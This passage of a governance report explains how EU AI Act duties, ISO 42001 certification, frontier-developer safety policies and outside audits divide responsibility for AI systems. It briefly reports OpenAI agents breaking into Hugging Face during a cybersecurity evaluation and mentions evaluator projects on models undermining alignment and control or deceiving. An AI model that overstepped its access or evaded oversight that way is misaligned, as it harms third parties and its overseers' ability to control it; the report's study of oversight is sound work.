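Once one of the three circumstances occurs, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chat assistant could easily include such a statement, but the triage vendor probably could not rely on one because its product was high-risk from the start.

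Article 25 also requires a provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing what information, access and assistance the provider will receive. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. When an AI system is a safety component of a product such as a lift, and reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer counts as the system's provider. The July 2026 amendments made breaches of the duties to cooperate and to make supplier agreements punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

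The rules assess one system at a time, which works poorly for a chain of connected systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' surgical risk and a second vendor's ward alarm uses that score to set its thresholds. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores unlike those its vendor used to validate it, and may perform worse even though the alarm itself has not changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so neither vendor has a clear duty to reassess the pair.

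### What a certificate covers

An organisation seeking a 42001 certificate for its management system proposes its own scope. Schellman finds that companies usually define it around services they sell. A hospital should therefore check first whether the vendor's scope includes the triage assistant.

Even if the vendor conforms to the standard, its assistant may still be unsafe, because the standard requires processes for finding and treating risks but sets no level of accuracy for ranking patients. Suppose the vendor measures accuracy by age group, as its procedure requires, and finds that the assistant gives older patients too low a priority. The vendor records the risk, a manager accepts it, and the company schedules a review for the following year. An auditor could find that the management system worked as the standard requires, even though the assistant still makes older patients wait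 too long.

A certificate for the assistant itself would have to identify what the certification body assessed. BSI has invited comments on a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 26741, that would set minimum elements for describing the assessed system, including its boundaries, intended purpose and operating context. According to the proposal, current descriptions vary so much in structure, terminology and detail that results from different certification bodies are hard to compare.

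The Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system and to show that the AI system meets the technical requirements. A 42001 certificate mainly concerns the provider's management processes.

### Internal control and notified bodies

The Act provides two routes for showing that a high-risk system conforms. In the first, internal control (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the requirements. In the second (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*), a notified body assesses both. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the task.

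The choice between them depends on the type of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains:

- For biometric systems, including emotion recognition, the provider must use a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications.
- For the other uses in Annex III, among them recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider must use internal control. The procedure has no place for a notified body.
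- For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the Act's requirements added to it.

Most uses that the Act lists as high-risk will therefore reach the market without compulsory outside assessment. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, internal control is a first-party activity that ends in a declaration. An employer that sees the CE marking on a recruitment tool knows that the provider vouches for the tool, but may wrongly assume that an outside body does too. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to these uses, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

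The triage assistant could fall into two groups. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, which suggests that the vendor would use internal control. If the assistant also qualifies as a medical device, the July 2026 amendments require the vendor to follow the medical device procedure, and EU device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The article on starting dates has no separate rule for systems in both groups, so a cautious vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

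### A self-certified emotion recognition system

An experiment in Austria shows what an implementer can learn by assessing its own system. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) worked on software that recognises emotions in faces. It came from RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to change a film according to whether the viewer looks angry, fearful, calm or surprised. The original software was no longer being developed, so the researchers rebuilt it and started from the copy.

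They assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They chose reliability and fairness and, for lack of time, left out other dimensions with the same medium level of risk.

The rebuilt model was correct about 54% of the time. Further testing showed that its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split between four emotions would give. The original system's documentation had reported only accuracy, so it had not revealed this. The training images also lacked information on age, sex or race, which made it impossible to check fairness.

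The researchers then built a larger model, added a third set of images and labelled all the images by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 79%. The researchers counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. But if both figures describe the same images, the new model is overconfident by about 11 percentage points, which would mislead users who trusted its scores.

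In the fairness tests, accuracy differed by about 4 points between women and men and by about 8 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups. The researchers judged both gaps acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers could not find more images of older people and noted that the installation was not aimed mainly at them. They recorded the weakness as a known limitation and concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness requirements. They added that the problem would have to be resolved before the system could be certified for other uses. An independent assessor might have accepted the same reasoning, but would have had less incentive to do so.

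Autischer and colleagues state that their result does not establish compliance with the Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the law, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. The assessment also left out the formal procedure that ends in an EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 43, because emotion recognition is a biometric use, a provider with no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply must go to a notified body, so self-assessment would not be a lawful route for this system. The exercise was useful for finding faults, and a company could do the same during development, long before it needs a certificate.

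### The triage assistant before and after retraining

Suppose the Act's high-risk duties are in force and the hospital uses the triage assistant as the vendor supplied it. The duties fall on three organisations:

- The model company must follow the rules for general-purpose models, which include giving the vendor technical information about the model. It must also agree in writing with the vendor on the access and assistance that the vendor needs.
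- The vendor has the full set of provider duties. It must show that the assistant ranks patients accurately enough for its purpose, complete the conformity assessment, write the instructions for use and correct faults that emerge later.
- The hospital must follow those instructions, put competent staff in charge of overseeing the assistant, monitor how it performs and stop using it if it appears to endanger patients. It must also tell patients that the assistant plays a part in decisions about them.

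Suppose the hospital retrains the assistant on its own emergency records because its patients are older than those in the vendor's data. It should first read the vendor's documentation. If the vendor planned for customers to retrain the assistant, tested the effects and set limits, and the hospital stays within those limits, each keeps the duties it had before.

If the vendor made no such plan, whether the hospital becomes the provider depends on what the retraining changes. Suppose the new version ranks older patients better but gives children with fever too low a priority. The retraining has affected the assistant's accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements, so the hospital has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider of the retrained version. It would then have to produce technical documentation, run a quality management system and put the assistant through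 a new conformity assessment, even though it doesn't intend to sell the assistant. If the assistant is a medical device, that may mean hiring a notified body. The hospital also keeps its duties as deployer.

The vendor stops being the provider of this hospital's version but remains the provider of the version that other hospitals use. It must give the hospital its documentation, warn it of known failures and allow it to run tests. The model company's duties under the general-purpose rules stay the same. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the hospital would become the provider of the underlying model only if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) sets the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the original training compute, far more than a hospital would use. The hospital now needs a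 written agreement with the companies that supply the system's parts, including the model company, with which it may never have had a contract.

The vendor's 42001 certificate remains valid throughout because the vendor's management system has not changed. The certificate has little bearing on the retrained assistant, and the certification body might never hear about the retraining.

The hospital can find out whether it has become a provider only by testing the new version. A bad result would give it a long list of duties, so it has a reason not to test too thoroughly. It is safer to decide before the retraining begins who will test the new version, for which groups of patients, and what result would make the hospital return to the vendor's original.

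## Policy owners: who answers inside the organisation

If the hospital decides in advance which test result would make it return to the vendor's triage assistant, the policy owner must approve that limit and defend it when the results arrive and the project team wants to carry on. A policy owner can approve an internal safety policy, change it and grant exceptions to it. An organisation can split these powers between people, but outsiders will then find it harder to learn who answers for a bad rule.

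The vendor needs a policy owner too. Suppose its policy bars any new version of the assistant from going live until testers have measured its accuracy for each age group, and limits how far any group may fall below the average. Several other people have duties connected with that policy without owning it:

- The risk owner decides what to do about a particular danger, within the limits of the policy. The product director might accept slightly lower accuracy for patients over 80.
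- The control operator carries out a safeguard, such as running the comparison between age groups.
- The compliance officer checks whether staff follow the policy and whether the policy meets the law, but cannot waive it.
- The board questions the executives and can overrule or replace them. It rarely writes the policy.

If accuracy for older patients falls below the limit, the product director has to ask the policy owner for an exception. The limit gives little protection if the product director also owns the policy, because the person who wants the release can lower it.

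### The responsibility table

Many companies record these duties in a responsibility table, often called a RACI chart after its four columns: responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The vendor's might look like this:

| Item | Responsible: does the work | Accountable: approves it and answers for it | Consulted: gives views beforehand | Informed: hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing policy | Safety engineers | Clinical safety director | Doctors, lawyers, product director | All staff |
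| Tests of a new version | Test team | Head of engineering | Clinical safety director | Product director |
| Accepting a weakness within the limit | Product analysts | Product director | Test team | Clinical safety director |
| Exception to the policy | Product director, who makes the case | Clinical safety director | Test team, compliance officer | Board |

An item may have several responsible people but only one accountable person. If two people were accountable, each could assume that the other had dealt with a problem, and staff could take a request to whichever was more likely to agree. A committee can be accountable if it decides as one body and records its decisions.

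The chart shows who is accountable but not who can question that person and demand an answer. In Bovens's terms, it identifies an actor but no forum. People whom the company consults have no veto, so the clinical safety director could hear every objection from the test team and still grant the exception. A company could fix this by adding a column for the forum.

### Top management and the three lines

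ISO/IEC 42001 places the policy owner's duty on top management, meaning the person or group that directs the organisation at the highest level. Top management must establish an AI policy, provide resources, assign responsibilities and review the management system at planned intervals. It must also give someone the authority to report to it on how well the system is working.

According to Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2026), a certification auditor expects to see documents including an AI policy signed by top management, a record of assigned roles, internal audit reports and records of management reviews. The auditor usually starts with the Statement of Applicability, in which the company goes through the standard's 38 reference controls and justifies any it leaves out. An auditor would learn more about who really owns the policy by asking who granted the last exception to it than by checking the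 signature, which only shows who approved it on one day.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model describes how a large organisation can check itself. The first line consists of the people who build and run the product and manage its risks. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

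The policy owner fits best in the second line, with some independence from sales targets and release dates. Internal audit can then check whether the policy is sound as well as whether staff follow it. In ISO/IEC terms, all three lines are still first-party because the company controls them.

### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has applied similar thinking to the companies that build the most capable models. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter deals with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The experts who led the work on the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

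The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides the management of that risk into four responsibilities and describes an allocation that would satisfy it:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers below them.
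- Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also be in charge of research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk.
- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

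The last three correspond closely to the three lines. A company that adopts the whole allocation, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the Code. Small companies may use a simpler version. The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which matters because a risk officer who cannot run tests has to rely on the research team's results.

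"Ownership" here means responsibility for the risk. The Code does not assign the power to change the safety policy. Each company must describe how it updates its framework and how it decides that an update is "confirmed", meaning it has received whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. The Code bars the head of research from serving as the monitoring executive, but its definition of "confirmed" does not stop the same person from approving a weaker policy.

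### Named roles at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer proposes updates to the policy, approves decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, ensures that the policy has enough resources and makes judgment calls on how to interpret it. The officer also receives reports of possible breaches. Staff can instead report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member.

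OpenAI has two documents with different arrangements. One, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the company's approach to severe risks. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions, with or without the group's participation.

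The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond the law in places.

| Power | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
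|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Open; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, or any of five senior safety, security, compliance and legal officers |
| Approving changes | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or designee | No named approver; the legal department runs the process and two boards see material changes |
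| Deciding on deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse the decision | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a separate body to hold the company to its mission. The trust and the board must also approve a risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose similar risks.

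OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows the rule of one accountable person more closely than Anthropic does, but that person can both accept a risk and change the policy that limits it. Anthropic has two accountable people and no stated procedure for resolving disagreements between them, but neither can rewrite the policy without the board. The board's involvement is the better safeguard against a convenient change, although it doesn't seem to slow the company down much, since Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026.

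Anthropic and OpenAI both have something close to an exception, though neither calls it that. Anthropic's officer can interpret the policy. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

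Job titles can also change faster than the documents that name them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied this and said its research leaders in the relevant fields all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose updates, so an auditor should ask who exercises that power now.

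### When a developer writes its own requirements

These documents are frontier AI frameworks, in which developers of the most capable models state how they will assess and limit severe risks. Unlike the triage vendor, a frontier developer is audited against requirements it wrote itself.

Critics can argue that such an audit means very little, because a favourable result shows only that the company followed its own latest policy. A developer can set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, or word its requirements so loosely that almost any conduct complies. The policy owner can also change any requirement that still constrains the company.

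Changes to Anthropic's policy give the critics some support. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

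That may be right, but it leaves an auditor with less to check. Anthropic still promises to maintain certain protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether the results were safe.

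OpenAI's clause about rivals, introduced in April 2025, caused a similar dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the change and that some praised the company for voluntarily publishing an updated framework.

A policy owner can fail by changing a rule too late as well as by weakening it. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of capability it defines. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to the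 April 2025 framework.

The best reply to the critics is that law can set requirements for a developer's framework and still let the developer write it. For example, Section 111 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework would have to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, decisions to deploy a model or use it internally, third-party assessment, and the security of model weights.

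If the developer made a "material modification", it would have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The draft defines a material modification as a significant change in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. Penalties for violating the section could reach $1 million a day.

These rules are better at preventing omissions than weak requirements. A developer could not leave internal use out of its framework or quietly delete an awkward promise, and researchers could compare thresholds across companies. But a developer could cover all ten subjects and still set its thresholds too high. The Secretary of Commerce could issue regulations on thresholds, but that power would expire after three years, as would section 111 itself unless Congress renewed it.

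Under Section 112, a government-licensed outside verifier would judge whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. The test is whether safeguards are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The critics' objection is much weaker here because the developer did not write the test. But the test requires a broad judgment about benefits and risks, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

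### A policy loosened shortly before an audit

Suppose the draft is law and a developer's framework requires outside experts to test every model's hacking ability before staff may use it. In March, the developer lets staff use a new model without the test. On 10 June, three weeks before an audit of the first half of the year, the policy owner changes the rule to require the test only before public release. The developer then has until 10 July to publish the change and the reasons for it.

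The change should not excuse what happened in March. The old rule applied until 10 June, so the verifier should record more than two months of non-compliance. After the audit, the developer must send the government a copy of the framework "applicable to the audited period". The draft seems to assume there is only one version. If the developer attached only the June text, an official reading its report could miss the breach. Anthropic revised its framework four times in 2026, so an audit period will probably often include several versions, and the report should contain all of them, with dates.

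After 10 June, the developer complies with its own rule. The verifier can still find the new rule inadequate and recommend restoring the old one. The developer may refuse, but it would have to report what, if anything, it had done in response and include the verifier's signed opinion on whether that was enough. This does constrain the developer, but only after staff have been using the untested model for months.

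The developer might also argue that the change was not material and needed no notice, which can be hard to settle. For example, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, excluding all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026), in its public history of the policy, calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's stated reason was that the relevant danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from theft by employees. This is plausible, but an auditor should still ask about the timing.

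An earlier case shows a better way to handle a missed requirement. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic explained that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. Readers could see the breach, the looser rule and the reason together, and judge whether the reason was good enough.

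The draft would not guarantee that much. Its ban on knowingly false statements covers the reports that accompany new models, but not the justification for changing a framework. Verifiers could make up for this by asking for dated records of who proposed a change, who approved it, and what they already knew about missed tests. Legislators could also require developers to publish their reasons before weakening a framework. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, while OpenAI's governance framework allows 30 days afterwards.

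Even a strict notice rule would miss exceptions. If the framework had allowed the policy owner to waive the hacking test for internal use, the developer could have granted a waiver in March without changing the text. It would have had no modification to publish and could have said that it had followed its framework throughout. A verifier should therefore ask for a list of every exception and disputed interpretation since the last audit, with the name of the person who approved each one.

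## Auditors: what they examine, what access they get and what they may report

Auditors judge evidence against set requirements. A verifier who reads a developer's list of exceptions and concludes that the developer broke its own framework is therefore doing an auditor's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most advanced developers, would also have auditors check a company's factual claims. An auditor might check, for example, whether a developer used as much computing power to train a model as it reported.

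The judgment distinguishes an auditor from several other people who may examine the same system. Suppose the triage vendor invites all of them in.

An evaluator measures how the assistant performs and might find that it ranks patients as an experienced doctor would in 91% of cases. That figure becomes audit evidence only when someone compares it with a requirement, such as a minimum of 90%. OpenAI says the outside laboratories that test its models do open-ended work, using their own methods to reach a claim about a capability. Such work can be more useful than an audit when nobody yet knows what to require. British and American government institutes have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

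A red-teamer tries to make the assistant fail, perhaps by describing a heart attack in vague or misleading terms. One success proves that the assistant has a weakness, but a red-teamer who finds no weaknesses in a week may have missed some, because the result depends so much on the tester's skill.

A consultant tells the vendor how to meet the requirements. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars those bodies from selling such advice. Their auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want audit reports on frontier developers to include recommendations for fixing problems. Developers would find that useful, but an auditor who recommends a safeguard has a stake in later finding that it works.

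An auditor's right to access usually comes only from a contract. If the vendor refuses access, the auditor can withhold a favourable judgment or withdraw from the audit. An inspector with legal powers can insist on access. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a market surveillance authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and a provider that refuses breaks the law.

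### Auditing a management system

If the vendor wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certification body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which begins with a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the auditors read the vendor's documents and decide whether the vendor is ready for the second. In the second, they examine whether the management system works in practice, usually on site, by interviewing staff, watching them work and sampling records.

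Suppose the vendor's policy requires accuracy tests by age group before each release, and the vendor released twelve versions last year. The auditors ask for the test results for five of them and receive four. The missing result is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. One missed test would probably be minor, but three out of five would suggest that the policy is not working.

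The vendor must find the cause and propose both a correction for the fault itself, such as running the missing test, and a corrective action for its cause, perhaps changing the release software to block any version without a test result. The certification body must verify the remedy for a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but it may accept a plan for a minor one. Someone outside the audit team then makes the certification decision.

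Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year. They cover only part of the system, and the vendor needs a fuller recertification audit before its three-year certificate expires. By the first surveillance visit, the vendor may have released another twelve versions, and the auditors will have seen no records for seven of the original twelve.

An auditor could follow all these steps and still know little about AI. In the triage audit, a generalist could confirm that a test result exists without noticing that the test included only fourteen patients over 80, too few to show anything about that group. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), supplements the general standard to address this problem. It sets generic and specific requirements for technical competence and includes provisions on how people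 demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Certification bodies may also bring in outside technical experts.

ISO/IEC 42006 also has a binding annex on audit time, with nine pages of worked examples. This should make it harder for certification bodies to win customers by offering audits too short to find problems.

### Four levels of assurance

Sampling is riskier at a frontier developer, which may run dozens of models and change them weekly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can be true of the systems the auditor examined but not of the company as a whole, a mistake they call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor may test a well-guarded public model while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. The developer may connect the model to a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when engineers combine them into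 an agent. Or the public service may be secure while thieves can copy the model's weights from a research server.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit guards against such mistakes. At each level, auditors get all the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
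| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key models; unredacted safety cases; records of computing power; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
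| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

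A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. At AAL-1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they check most or all of the safety case themselves, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

The levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in a conclusion, whether that conclusion is favorable or unfavorable. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues give a sample AAL-1 finding that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, though longer testing or a better team might have found some.

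They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that within the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They don't yet recommend the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, for any developer, because neither was feasible in January 2026. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 could eventually help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety, since neither would trust the other's assurances.

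The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Under the standards of some other fields, an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit because it relies so heavily on the company's own statements. The field also lacks agreed, detailed criteria for judging a frontier developer, so even an AAL-2 auditor may have only the developer's own framework to judge it against.

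Both of the levels within reach assume the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors. AAL-2 would be least reliable for a developer with a very dangerous model and a rival close behind, because that developer would have the most reason to hide something. Several of the authors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the practical difficulties well but have an interest in the demand for audits.

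Because audit findings go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions every finding depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. A material change in those conditions would automatically downgrade the finding until someone reviewed it. For the triage assistant, this would be more effective than an annual visit, provided the scheme defined a material change precisely enough for software to detect one.

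### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for them: confirming a developer's own assessments, testing its conclusions by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks.

Confirmation is the closest to auditing. One assessor might repeat a test in which the model fell just short of a dangerous threshold. Another might examine whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. A third might follow the whole argument from test results to the release decision, looking for weak inferences. Each method has limits. Repeating tests is expensive, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Reviewing a test's design cannot reveal mistakes staff made when running it.

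Under the definition used here, an assessor performs an audit when it confirms that a developer's tests met the developer's internal requirements, although the Forum says its account does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance. Supplying extra staff is not an audit, because those staff help the developer with its own tests.

The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree mainly about who controls the inquiry. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, with outside work complementing internal processes, not replacing them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. A developer that chooses the timing can easily miss the period that matters, though the Forum has a point that internal teams know their systems best and that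 few outside organisations can do this work.

That objection became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that outsiders need to work inside the company with an employee's access.

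### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies promised such access in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators who would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive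 information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction can remove. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have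 surprised them.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and say whether its findings depended on the redactions. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

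Those rights make the redactions much less misleading, because readers know that something is missing and roughly where. Readers still have to trust METR's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions. Someone besides Anthropic and METR could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

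OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Two of the projects show how specific those scopes are:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that people use to align and control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the work covers training, evaluation and use inside the company, under "scoped rules of access".
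- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine both the scope and the quality of those tests.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. The assessors can refuse a delay, though one who hopes to be invited back may find that hard. If OpenAI releases the model during the delay, however short, the findings can no longer influence the decision to release it.

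The two companies therefore differ most in scope. METR's team at Anthropic has broad access from the start, while each assessor at OpenAI has a defined task. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, which companies made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

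Broad access does not satisfy everyone either. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. If it did, METR could say so publicly and damage the company's reputation. Bovens would count that as a consequence, but it is the only one METR can impose.

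### When the client sets the scope

An evaluator is an auditor if it has a requirement or claim to judge, enough evidence to judge it, and the freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion. This doesn't depend on whether the client decides what it examines or whether it may publish its findings. A company seeking an ISO 42001 certificate, for example, proposes its own scope, and the public normally sees the certificate but not the audit report.

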